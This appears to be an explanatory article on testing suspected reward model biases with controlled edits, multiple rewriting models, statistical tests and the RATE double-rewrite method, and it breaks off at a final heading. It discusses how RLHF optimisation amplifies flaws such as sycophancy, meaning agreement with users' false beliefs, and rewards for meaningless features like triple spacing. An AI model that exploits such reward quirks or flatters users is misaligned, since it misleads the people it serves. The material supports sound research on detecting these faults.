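# Confirming suspected reward model biases with controlled edits and statistical tests

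## What a candidate reward model bias is and how an edit can test it

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number representing how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the numbers only approximate what people want. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) that one leading reward model often gives a higher score to a response with extra spaces between its words.

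A reward model is biased when it consistently prefers responses with a certain feature and people do not. Language models can now propose hundreds of possible biases, so the harder job is to find out which ones are real. The basic method is to edit a response so that only the suspected feature changes, then check whether the score changes. Most of the difficulty is in keeping everything else about the response the same.

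### How a score comes about and what training does with it

A reward model learns from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training fits the model so that its scores reproduce those picks. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(a person picks response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

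A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. The penalty for each comparison in the data is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. With a gap of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen response higher and 2.13 if it scored the other one higher.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the penalty does not fix the general level of the scores from one prompt to the next. A recipe that scores 4 and a Python fix that scores 3 may therefore be equally good.

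The penalty also doesn't depend on why people preferred an answer. If longer answers tended to win because they held more information, a model can lower its penalty by rewarding length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that such regularities get too much weight because a single number captures them more easily than a nuanced quality like conciseness. Biases can also come from the language model a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open-weight reward models and traced differences in the values they express to the language models they were built from.

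A skewed score does harm mainly because developers optimise against it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this changes the frequency of any feature of the responses, using an idealised form of training in which the policy (the language model under training) gains reward but is penalised for drifting from its starting behaviour. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In an invented example, a feature appears in 10 per cent of answers and adds exactly one point to the reward, whatever else the answer contains. Its share grows to 23 per cent with β at 1, and to 69 per cent with β at 3. A feature that the policy never produces stays at zero, however high its reward would have been.

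Shapira and colleagues also checked the direction of the effect on public reward models, using sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then applied best-of-N, which draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on those where correcting answers did.

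### Attributes, pairs and the two-part definition

Wang and colleagues' definitions make a suspected bias testable. They define an *attribute* as a feature of a response, described in words, together with a rule for deciding whether a text has it. The rule can be a pattern match, such as a check for a bulleted list, or a question to another language model. A *candidate bias* is an attribute that someone suspects of raising the reward even though people do not want it in responses.

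A *counterfactual pair* is two responses to one prompt that should differ only in the attribute. Wang and colleagues make these pairs with a *rewriter*, a separate language model instructed to make a minimal, targeted change and leave length, style and tone alone. Most of the attributes that reached their final test rarely appeared in unedited responses, so the original response could usually serve as the version without the attribute, and the rewriter only had to add it.

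Two numbers then summarise the pairs. *Bias strength* describes the reward model:

bias strength = mean of (reward with the attribute − reward without it), over all pairs

The mean depends on the set of prompts, and a different set can reverse its sign, so a claim that a reward model favors triple spacing is incomplete without a description of the prompts. On Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that topped a standard benchmark when Wang and colleagues wrote, triple spacing has a bias strength of +2.37 when users seek affirmation for a conspiracy theory and −3.68 when they want a workplace email drafted.

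The other number, the *judge win rate*, is a proxy for what people want. It is the share of pairs in which a reference judge prefers the response with the attribute, with ties counting half. Wang and colleagues use a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge because human judgement at this scale is costly. This assumes that the model's verdicts broadly match people's, and they print sample pairs so that readers can check.

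A candidate counts as a bias when its bias strength is above zero and its judge win rate is below one half. Three candidates for Skywork-V2-8B show why both conditions are needed. Ranges in the table cover three rewriters. The spelling figures come from a batch scored early in the search, so they are rougher than the others.

| Candidate | Prompts | Bias strength | Judge win rate | A bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
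| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 0.50 | No: the judge is indifferent |
| Minor spelling errors | Opinions on politics | −0.40 | 0.06 | No: the reward falls as well |

Adding "Hope this helps!" raises the reward by about 0.9, even though the phrase tells the user nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that increase raises a response's chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 71%. The phrase still doesn't meet the definition of a bias, because the judge does not disfavor it.

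### Why comparing ready-made responses misleads

Comparing responses without editing them would take much less work. One could collect many responses, sort them by whether they have the attribute, and subtract one group's average reward from the other's. Wang and colleagues call a version of this method natural but don't use it because many attributes are too rare to sample.

A worse problem is that other features can vary along with the one being tested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the tone of a text. Suppose that the very negative responses in a collection also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference between the averages then mixes the effect of tone with the effect of typos, and it can be large even if the reward model is insensitive to tone. As an invented example, suppose a reward model ignores tone but deducts 2 points for typos,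 which appear in 60 per cent of negative reviews and 10 per cent of positive ones. Negative reviews then lose 1.2 points on average and positive ones 0.2. A naive comparison would therefore overstate the effect of positive tone by 1 point, since its true effect is zero. Collecting more reviews would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

The standard cure comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Every response has two *potential outcomes*: the version of it with the attribute, Y(1), and the version without, Y(0), identical in all other respects. The *average treatment effect* is the expected difference in reward between them:

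average treatment effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here X is the prompt, R is the reward, and E is the average over the population of prompts and responses. A data set contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other. Bias strength is this quantity, provided the pairs differ only in the attribute.

In this notation, the naive comparison equals the effect of the attribute on the responses that have it, plus an error, which is the gap in reward that would remain between the two groups if no response had the attribute. In the invented example, the effect is zero and typos cause the entire remaining gap of one point. Comparing each response with an edited version of itself removes this gap.

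However, adding an attribute and removing it can give different results. Reber and colleagues distinguish the average effect on responses that already have the attribute from the average effect on those that lack it, and they find that the two can differ substantially. Most of the tests by Wang and colleagues start from responses without the attribute, so they measure the effect of adding it. This effect seems the more useful of the two for studying what a policy might learn in training.

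Reber and colleagues also built a test with a known answer, since whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its reward. They planted typos only in the reviews that started with a vowel. The naive estimate then showed that starting with a vowel lowered the reward, and the apparent harm grew with the proportion of misspelled words. On ordinary data, across several well-ranked reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their own estimator, which rewrites each response twice to cancel unwanted changes. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, but Fein and colleagues still count length among the faults that persist, so the question remains open.

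Real attributes are often correlated in this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that sycophancy and length are statistically associated in language model responses, so a set of sycophantic answers will tend to differ in length from a set of non-sycophantic ones. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Leng and colleagues that reward models score a response higher when its stated numerical confidence is higher and the rest of the text is the same. That difference in score can therefore be attributed to stated confidence alone.

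The naive comparison has one legitimate use, which is predicting the effect of optimisation. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, comparing a policy's own responses to the same prompt in this way predicts whether gentle optimisation will make an attribute more common. An attribute can spread because it is correlated with something the reward model favours. But a developer who wants to repair the reward model needs to know whether it responds to the attribute itself or to the correlated feature, and only the edit tests that.

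### From eight differences to a p-value

Even a perfect edit gives a different result on every prompt, so a positive average may be luck. The usual check is a paired t-test. It takes the difference in reward within each counterfactual pair and asks whether the mean of those differences is large compared with their scatter:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

Here n is the number of pairs, and the quantity in brackets is the standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary across repeats of the experiment with new prompts.

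In an invented example, a researcher edits one response to each of eight prompts and subtracts the reward without the attribute from the reward with it. The differences are 0.6, −0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.5. Their mean, the estimated bias strength, is 0.35. Their standard deviation is about 0.39, and dividing it by √8 gives a standard error of about 0.14. Dividing the mean by the standard error gives a t of about 2.5. If the true mean difference were zero, a t at least that large would arise about 2 per cent of the time with eight pairs (seven degrees of freedom), so the p-value is about 0.02. The test is one-sided because a candidate bias has to raise the reward.

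A p-value of 0.02 means that data at least this extreme would occur about 2 per cent of the time if there were no effect. It does not mean that the candidate has a 98 per cent chance of being a real bias. How much the result should raise confidence in the candidate depends on how plausible the candidate was beforehand and how many others went through the same test. The calculation also assumes that the eight pairs are independent, so they cannot all be edits of a single response.

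Pairing makes a small difference much easier to detect. Suppose raw rewards vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3, which is quite possible when the level of the scores has no fixed meaning across prompts. Comparing eight responses that have the attribute with eight unrelated ones that lack it would give a standard error of 1.5, and the same mean difference of 0.35 would be indistinguishable from noise.

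The judge's verdicts also need a test, and Wang and colleagues run one-sided t-tests on both measures. Suppose that on these same eight pairs, the judge prefers the response with the attribute twice, declares one tie and prefers the other response five times. The judge win rate is 2.5 out of 8, or 0.31, but the p-value is about 0.14, which is weak evidence that the true rate is below one half. A verdict of win, lose or tie carries less information than a difference in scores, so eight pairs can be enough to show that the attribute raises the reward but too few to show whether the judge disfavors it.

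### Three ways to be misled

Even when both tests come out well, the result can mislead in three ways, one of which is that the edit changed something else. In one of the pairs that Wang and colleagues print, a user seeks support for a conspiracy theory and the original response is a five-word refusal. The rewriter, asked to suggest a mental health professional in case of distress, appends a thirteen-word sentence, which makes the response more than three times as long. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that the relation between length and reward flattens only beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so extra length is most likely to affect the reward for very short answers. The bias strength for this attribute lies between 2.46 and 3.20. The t-test cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the added length, because it measures only the total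 difference, all of which is then attributed to the advice.

The effect may also be real but too small to matter. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a large enough sample will make almost any difference statistically significant. With the same scatter as in the invented example, a mean difference of 0.02 would be significant at the conventional threshold of p = 0.05 with somewhat more than a thousand pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent.

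Finally, the candidate may stand out only by chance because hundreds were tried. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of searching for biases, each search tried 320 attributes. If none of them had any effect, about six would be expected to reach a p-value of 0.02 or lower by chance, and a researcher would notice those six. Statistical corrections for multiple testing can deal with this if the researcher counts every candidate tested and uses different prompts from those that suggested the candidates.

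## Repeating minimal edits with several rewriting models

The simplest way to avoid edits that change too much is to keep each edit small and have several language models make it, as Wang and colleagues do (ICML 2026). A small edit changes little besides the attribute. Any other changes should vary between rewriters, since one model may tidy the punctuation while another adds a polite phrase. If the reward rises whichever model makes the edit, one model's quirk is an unlikely explanation. Readers can also compare the two responses to look for other differences.

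In symbols, the bias strength measured with rewriter k is

d_k = τ + s + q_k

Here τ is the effect of the attribute itself, s is the effect of off-target changes that every rewriter makes, and q_k is the effect of off-target changes specific to rewriter k. Comparing rewriters reveals q_k, because q_k makes their results differ, but cannot reveal s, which is the same for all of them. The method therefore depends on s being small, and minimal edits are meant to keep it small.

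### What the rewriters may and may not change

Each rewriter receives the user's prompt, the original response and a description of the attribute. The new response must stand on its own, without mentioning the original or the attribute. The rewriter must also keep existing faults, including mistakes and harmful content, unless it has to change them to add the attribute. This rule matters because language models tend to improve text they edit, and a reward model may well reward the improvement.

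By default, Wang and colleagues try to keep length, style and tone the same, and they add to this list when they foresee another feature that could confound a test. When testing formatting, they also try to preserve factual content and all other formatting. When testing invented details, they also try to preserve whether the answer refuses or complies. Avoiding confounds therefore depends partly on a researcher anticipating them.

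They exclude attributes that a rewriter could add only through large changes. A rewriter can easily insert a closing phrase or a short checklist, but changing the line of argument would mean rewriting most of the answer. The exclusion makes the remaining pairs cleaner, but it probably prevents the method from testing broad qualities, such as how persuasive or condescending an answer is.

Three models then make the edits: GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI. A candidate bias passes if the effect holds for the edits from at least two models, since one might have made a mistake.

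### Four checks on the pairs

Wang and colleagues first checked that the rewriters had actually added the attribute. GPT-5-mini found it in 77.3 to 99.9 per cent of the edited responses, depending on which of the 17 final candidates was being tested, and in more than 91 per cent for at least 15 of them. Failures to add the attribute usually pull the measured effect towards zero, so they are more likely to hide a real bias than to produce a false one. The same happens when the original response already has the attribute. For example, one candidate attribute is telling users who believe a conspiracy theory that staying vigilant shows responsible scepticism. About a third of the unedited responses already did this, so both responses in those pairs have the attribute.

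The next check was whether the rewriters agreed. Across pairs, the reward differences from any two rewriters had a correlation of roughly 0.5, which Wang and colleagues consider substantial. If each difference is the sum of a part common to both rewriters and a part specific to one, a correlation of 0.5 means that the two parts contribute about equally to the variation. The difference in any single pair therefore depends a good deal on how the rewriter carries out the instruction. In the printed examples for one attribute, a brief quotation from a named official or organisation, one edit appended a denial by an invented newspaper editor, another added a game studio's supposed statement to a refusal, and a third turned the refusal itself into a studio's statement.

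They also compared the whole distribution of reward differences for four candidates. For triple spaces, the cumulative distributions for any two rewriters differed by at most 4 percentage points. For claims that the model "continuously learns", the largest gap was 14 to 16 points, which is too large to be explained by chance.

For the third check, GPT-5-mini graded how minimal each edit was on a scale from 1 to 10. A 10 means the two responses differ only in the attribute, and a 1 means the edit failed or produced what reads like a different response. It graded 493 edits from each rewriter. The share scoring 9 or 10 was 95 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 97 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 99 per cent for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's own edits were among those it graded, although it gave Grok's edits as many 10s as its own.

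Finally, a language model guessed the attribute from pairs of responses. Another model rated each guess against the true description from 1 to 5, where 4 means essentially the same meaning. Of the 255 guesses, 93 per cent scored 4 or 5, so the attribute is nearly always the most noticeable difference between the responses. A smaller difference could also appear in every pair without lowering this score.

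### Ten confirmations out of seventeen

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) on 20 topics, and 17 candidates from seven topics reached the final test set. Thirteen of these significantly raised the reward, 12 had a judge win rate significantly below one half, and ten met both conditions. The ten come from five topics: made-up events, the model's own consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour. They include triple spacing, bracketed explanations of technical terms in answers about consciousness, and a short checklist for reporting misconduct to a platform or the police.

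The results for individual rewriters show where the method works well. Each cell in the table gives the bias strength, with the judge win rate in brackets.

| Candidate | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96 (0.50) | +0.93 (0.50) | +0.88 (0.50) | No |
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 (0.02) | +1.20 (0.02) | +1.00 (0.02) | Yes |
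| Opens with a set sentence claiming objectivity | +1.16 (0.36) | +1.33 (0.41) | +1.32 (0.40) | Yes |
| Uses technical terms from cognitive psychology | +2.22 (0.21) | +0.42 (0.29) | +0.24 (0.23) | No |
| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | +2.68 (0.56) | +0.19 (0.46) | +0.67 (0.34) | No |
| Encourages the user to document evidence | +1.73 (0.32) | +2.08 (0.55) | −0.17 (0.11) | Yes |
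| Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.87 (0.23) | +1.57 (0.57) | +0.12 (0.21) | Yes |

Edits from all three rewriters change the reward by similar amounts for the first three candidates, whose descriptions specify almost exactly what to write. The results vary more when the description leaves room for interpretation. For example, a rewriter can use the vocabulary of cognitive psychology in many ways, and GPT-5-mini's edits raised the reward more than five times as much as those of either other model.

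Using several rewriters prevented some mistakes. One candidate, from the topic of brainstorming ideas for TikTok, had a bias strength of +6.37 with GPT-5-mini but only +0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and +0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast, and it failed. A researcher who had used only GPT-5-mini would have reported it as the largest bias in the final results.

The evidence is weaker for the last two rows of the table. Wang and colleagues apply the two-out-of-three rule to the reward and to the judge separately, so the two effects can come from different rewriters. For advice to document evidence, the edits by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 raise the reward, while the judge disfavors the edits by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-5-mini's edits show both effects for this attribute, and also for the description of mistakes that get people caught. Two of the ten confirmed biases therefore depend on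 a single rewriter to show the combination of effects that defines a bias. A stricter rule would require the same two rewriters to show both effects.

The rewriters also rank consistently. GPT-5-mini's edits produced the largest bias strength for 12 of the 17 candidates and Grok's for none, while by chance each rewriter would have the largest for about six. The average over all 17 was 2.0 for GPT-5-mini, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5-mini may express the attributes more fully, or it may make more off-target changes that raise the reward model's score. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so a bias strength from one rewriter is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

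### The triple-space case

Of the candidates, triple spacing suits the method best. The edit changes no words, and a few lines of code could make it without a language model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its average reward gain on questions about politics gives the spaced version a 77 per cent chance of beating the original, yet the judge preferred it in only 2 per cent of pairs.

None of the unedited responses in the fidelity check had triple spacing, so comparing ordinary responses would not have revealed this bias. The search starts with features that a language model identifies in high-scoring responses, then varies the promising ones over several rounds. Triple spacing was most likely one of these variations.

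Wang and colleagues then tried triple spacing on all 20 topics. It clearly raised the reward on 11 and lowered it on seven, with no clear effect on the other two. The reward rose by 2.31 points for questions about the model's consciousness and 1.09 for medical advice. For everyday how-to guides it rose by 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Triple spacing lowered the reward by 1.42 points on school mathematics, 2.20 on Python debugging and 2.34 on short explanations of science. The unweighted average over the 20 topics is only about 0.07, so a test that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

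It is unclear why the effect changes sign. The loss was greatest for workplace emails, so the damage that extra spaces can do to Python code does not fully explain it. A general preference for length also fits poorly, because the extra spaces lengthen responses on every topic. The reward model may favour the spacing mainly in weak answers. Wang and colleagues drew the original responses from six models, five of which have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and two of the three original responses printed for this attribute decline to give an opinion. Making the same edit to strong and weak answers to the same prompts would test that possibility.

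### Habits that the rewriters share

Research on machine editing suggests that different companies' models make similar off-target changes, so agreement between three of them is weaker evidence than it would be if those changes were independent. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model the first drafts of 86 student essays from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, along with comments from a human expert. They then compared the results with the students' own revisions, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, whereas the models made larger changes that all went the same way. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by 40 to 87 per cent and cut pronouns by 31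 to 56 per cent.

Telling a model to preserve the style only partly works, as van Nuenen found in *Voice Under Revision* (2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, and van Nuenen measured 13 features of style before and after. When asked only to improve the story, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction, for example towards longer words, more commas and fewer contractions. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of these shifts by 32 per cent. It did more to limit embellishments than to prevent the loss of features that the models tend to remove, such as first-person pronouns.

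The problem is probably smaller in tests of reward models than in either study. The prompts in those studies requested revisions of whole texts, while Wang and colleagues tell the rewriter to leave even mistakes alone. The studies also started from human writing, which has more irregularities to smooth away than a language model's response. But they show that models from different companies can make the same unrequested changes, and s represents those changes.

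Rewriters that share a habit can produce a false confirmation. Suppose that an attribute has no effect on the reward, but all three rewriters also make the response slightly more formal, which adds 0.4 points. Their other unintended changes shift the reward by +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so the measured bias strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attribute appears to raise the reward in all three cases, and with enough pairs each result will be statistically significant. Testing more prompts would not remove this error, and neither would adding a fourth rewriter with the same habit.

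Studies of question answering give further reason to doubt that different models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection of benchmark results and 60 per cent in another, about double the baseline or more. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so switching to stronger rewriters might not make them more independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also warns against treating agreement between models from different companies as evidence of correctness, though it draws on only 46 shared questions. Both studies tested question answering rather than editing, so neither gives a value for s.

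Some changes are common to all rewriters, whatever else the instructions say, because the attribute requires them. For example, the mental health advice more than tripled the length of a short refusal. In another pair from Wang and colleagues, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert and the original response refuses. The rewriter has to describe mistakes that get people caught, so the new response offers information that the refusal withheld.

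### What a grader of minimal edits can miss

The minimality grades may not fully resolve this worry. Nearly all the edits scored 9 or 10, but an edit can score 9 with small unnecessary changes if they make the response more natural or the attribute clearer, and a reward model might give a more natural response a higher score. Between 11 and 17 per cent of each rewriter's edits received a 9.

A language model that grades an edit also judges what looks important to a reader, but the reward model may respond to something else. *reWordBench* (2025) defines a robust reward model as one that gives similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. The triple-space result shows that Skywork-V2-8B does not meet this standard, because its score moves by more than a point on many topics when only the spacing changes. An edit that added the right attribute but also disturbed the spacing could therefore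 easily get a high grade for minimality and still give a misleading difference in reward.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to search for such weak spots deliberately. The procedure finds the words that most influence the difference between two scores, then has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the reward model's preference reverses, up to a limit of 15 times. An ordinary rewriter doesn't target the most sensitive words, so its accidental changes should matter less on average, but a small change in wording may still cause a large change in the reward.

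Graders may also be worse at noticing what an edit removes than what it adds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of language model judge on clinical notes. The judges distinguished notes with added or altered content from correct versions 79 to 94 per cent of the time. When content was missing, they did so 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where 50 is chance. If this carries over to edited responses, graders may miss the kind of change van Nuenen found, in which models keep removing certain features even when asked to preserve the style.

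Using more than one grader is a sensible precaution. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which proposes explanations of a reward model's preferences and tests them with edits, also grades edits from 1 to 10 but uses two judges to reduce its dependence on either. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was one of the three rewriters, and it also judged whether the attribute was present and was the only grader of minimality. A second grader would help catch errors specific to GPT-5-mini, but not errors that both graders make.

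Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot guarantee that the attributes are completely disentangled from other changes", even with several rewriters and a requirement of consensus. None of their four checks estimates s, because every edit they examine is meant to add the attribute and also introduces the shared off-target changes.

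## Rewriting twice to cancel unwanted changes

Small edits reduce the off-target changes common to all rewriters but can't eliminate them. Reber and colleagues try to cancel these changes with RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method they first posted in October 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They argue that a test should not compare an original response with a rewrite, because rewriting can change the reward even when the attribute has no effect. RATE therefore rewrites every response twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it, and compares the two rewrites. Both have passed through the same language model, so its off-target changes should affect both equally.

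Their rewriter, GPT-4o, habitually made changes they had not requested. When they told it to shorten a film review and change nothing else, it also deleted the HTML tags. It tended towards neat formatting and a slightly formal tone whether it lengthened or shortened a text. Reward models may well respond to such changes, since *reWordBench* found that leading models perform substantially worse when their inputs are reworded in ways that preserve the meaning or ranking.

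### One misspelt review

One of their examples comes from the test described earlier, in which they planted typos only in film reviews that start with a vowel. One review opens with a misspelt "It was great to see". GPT-4o's first rewrite drops "It was", so the review starts with a consonant, but it also corrects the spelling, which nobody had requested. The second rewrite restores "It was" and keeps the correct spelling.

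| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives −2.0, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives zero, as expected. The two-point loss came from the typos, which are in the original but in neither rewrite.

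Individual pairs still contain some noise. One review without planted typos started with a consonant and scored −5.2. It scored −5.2 again after the first rewrite made it start with a vowel, and −5.1 after the second made it start with a consonant again. Comparing the two rewrites gives a vowel effect of −0.1, although the true effect is presumably zero. The method needs many responses to average out such differences.

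### Effects on responses with and without the attribute

The order of the subtraction depends on where a response starts. Write y′ for the first rewrite, y″ for the second and R for the reward. If the original had the attribute, y′ lacks it and y″ has it again. If the original lacked the attribute, y′ has it and y″ does not. In both cases the estimate is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it:

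effect on responses that had the attribute = mean of R(y″) − R(y′), over those responses

effect on responses that lacked it = mean of R(y′) − R(y″), over those responses

effect on all responses = (n₁ × effect on those that had it + n₀ × effect on those that lacked it) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of responses that had the attribute and n₀ is the number that lacked it. Statisticians call the three estimates the average treatment effects on the treated, on the untreated and on the whole population, terms from the study of medical and social interventions.

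The effects on the treated and the untreated can differ because the two groups contain different kinds of response. As an invented example, suppose that a reward model adds 2 points for a bulleted list in answers to how-to questions and deducts 1 point for a list in answers to opinion questions. If 80 per cent of the answers that already have lists respond to how-to questions, the average effect on those answers is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. If only 30 per cent of the answers without lists do, the average effect on them is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. If 40 per cent of all answers have lists, the overall effect is 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.5. Reporting only the overall effect would be correct, but it would hide that adding lists to the answers without them slightly lowers their average reward.

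Reber and colleagues also suggest that reward models may be asymmetric because human preferences often are, citing prospect theory, which holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. This explanation doesn't work for a reward model that scores each response separately, because it gives the same two scores whichever version came first. Any gap between the two effects has to come from the responses themselves.

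### Why the unwanted changes cancel

The argument for RATE divides the features of a response into three parts. The attribute, w, is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic and the language, make up z. Features that rewriting may alter, such as spelling and layout, make up u.

Reber and colleagues then make two assumptions. One is that the alterable features add to the reward separately:

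reward = f(w, z) + g(u)

The functions f and g can take any form, so the value of the attribute may depend on the topic, but not on the spelling or layout. The other assumption is that each rewrite draws new values of u at random from a distribution that depends only on the rewriter, not on whether the attribute is being added or removed, or whether the text is an original or already a rewrite.

For a response that had the attribute, the three rewards are

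original = f(1, z) + g(u)

first rewrite = f(0, z) + g(u′)

second rewrite = f(1, z) + g(u″)

The two possible comparisons are then

original − first rewrite = [f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + [g(u) − g(u′)]

second rewrite − first rewrite = [f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + [g(u″) − g(u′)]

Both lines contain f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect of the attribute. In the first line, the remaining term compares the original's spelling and layout with the rewriter's, and that difference need not average to zero. In the second line, u″ and u′ come from the same distribution, so g(u″) and g(u′) have the same average and the remaining term averages to zero over many responses. The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies to responses that lacked the attribute.

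Reber and colleagues prove from these assumptions that all three estimates are unbiased and that their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, independently sampled responses, and a population in which some responses have the attribute and some don't. In the earlier equation d_k = τ + s + q_k, rewriting twice removes both s and q_k, whereas agreement between rewriters is informative only about q_k.

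The rewriter doesn't have to correct everything for this to work. In another vowel review that Reber and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o corrected the spelling in the opening sentence and left the rest unchanged. The remaining typos are in both rewrites, so they cancel as well. ArmoRM, a different reward model, scored the original 0.052 and both rewrites 0.062.

The algebra also gives the direction of a single rewrite's error. Let b be the average reward that a response gains when the rewriter tidies it. For responses that had the attribute, only the version without it gets tidied, so the estimate is the true effect minus b. For responses that lacked it, the estimate is the true effect plus b. If the two groups are equally large and equally untidy, these errors cancel in the overall average. They don't cancel when untidiness is correlated with the attribute, as it was after typos were planted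 in the vowel reviews.

A test that only adds the attribute doesn't cancel the rewriter's other changes. Most of the tests by Wang and colleagues are of this kind, so a rewriter that also tidies the text would inflate their estimates of bias strength. But b should be smaller in their study for two reasons, though nobody has measured it there. They tell the rewriter to leave mistakes in place, which is more specific than the instruction to "change *nothing* else" that GPT-4o disregarded in the vowel reviews. Their originals also come from language models, and such text probably has less to tidy than film reviews from the internet.

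### Three tests

An estimate of a causal effect is hard to check because the true effect is usually unknown. Reber and colleagues worked around this by correlating the attribute with another feature in the data and strengthening the correlation step by step. Since the reward model stays the same, a sound estimate should not change. In two of the three tests, they also had good reason to expect an effect of about zero.

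| Attribute | Scoring model | Tied to | Expected effect | Naive comparison | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Typos | About zero | Increasingly negative | Increasingly negative | Near zero |
| Length | DistilBERT sentiment classifier | Positive sentiment | About zero | Changes strongly | Near zero, then increasingly negative | Near zero |
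| Helpfulness | ArmoRM | Complexity | Positive and constant | Rises | Nearly constant | Nearly constant |

The vowel test most clearly shows the benefit of the second rewrite. As the share of misspelt words rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted in the same direction as the naive comparison, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The length test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since a classifier also turns a text into a number and a review's length should have little to do with whether it is positive. Reber and colleagues give the sample size as 9,374 film reviews, although the group sizes they list add up to about 9,150. They sampled these so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50 to 100 per cent, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50 per cent to zero. The single-rewrite estimate was far less wrong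 than it was with typos, but it still became steadily more negative as these shares diverged. This may be because rewriting makes a review's sentiment plainer. A long positive review would then score higher after shortening, and a short negative one would score lower after lengthening, so length would seem to reduce the score in both cases.

The helpfulness test used 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer data set. Its right answer is unknown, though helpful responses are expected to score higher. The naive estimate rose as helpful responses became more complex. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly level, and Reber and colleagues judge the double rewrite steadier. The evidence for rewriting twice rather than once therefore comes mostly from the typos, which they added in large numbers (30 per cent of the words in the example above).

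A flat line in such a test shows only that features of the original responses no longer affect the estimate. If the rewriter introduced the same error every time it added the attribute, the line would be just as flat but at the wrong height. The vowel and length tests would reveal this error because the correct height is about zero, but the helpfulness test would not.

### How much of length bias is real

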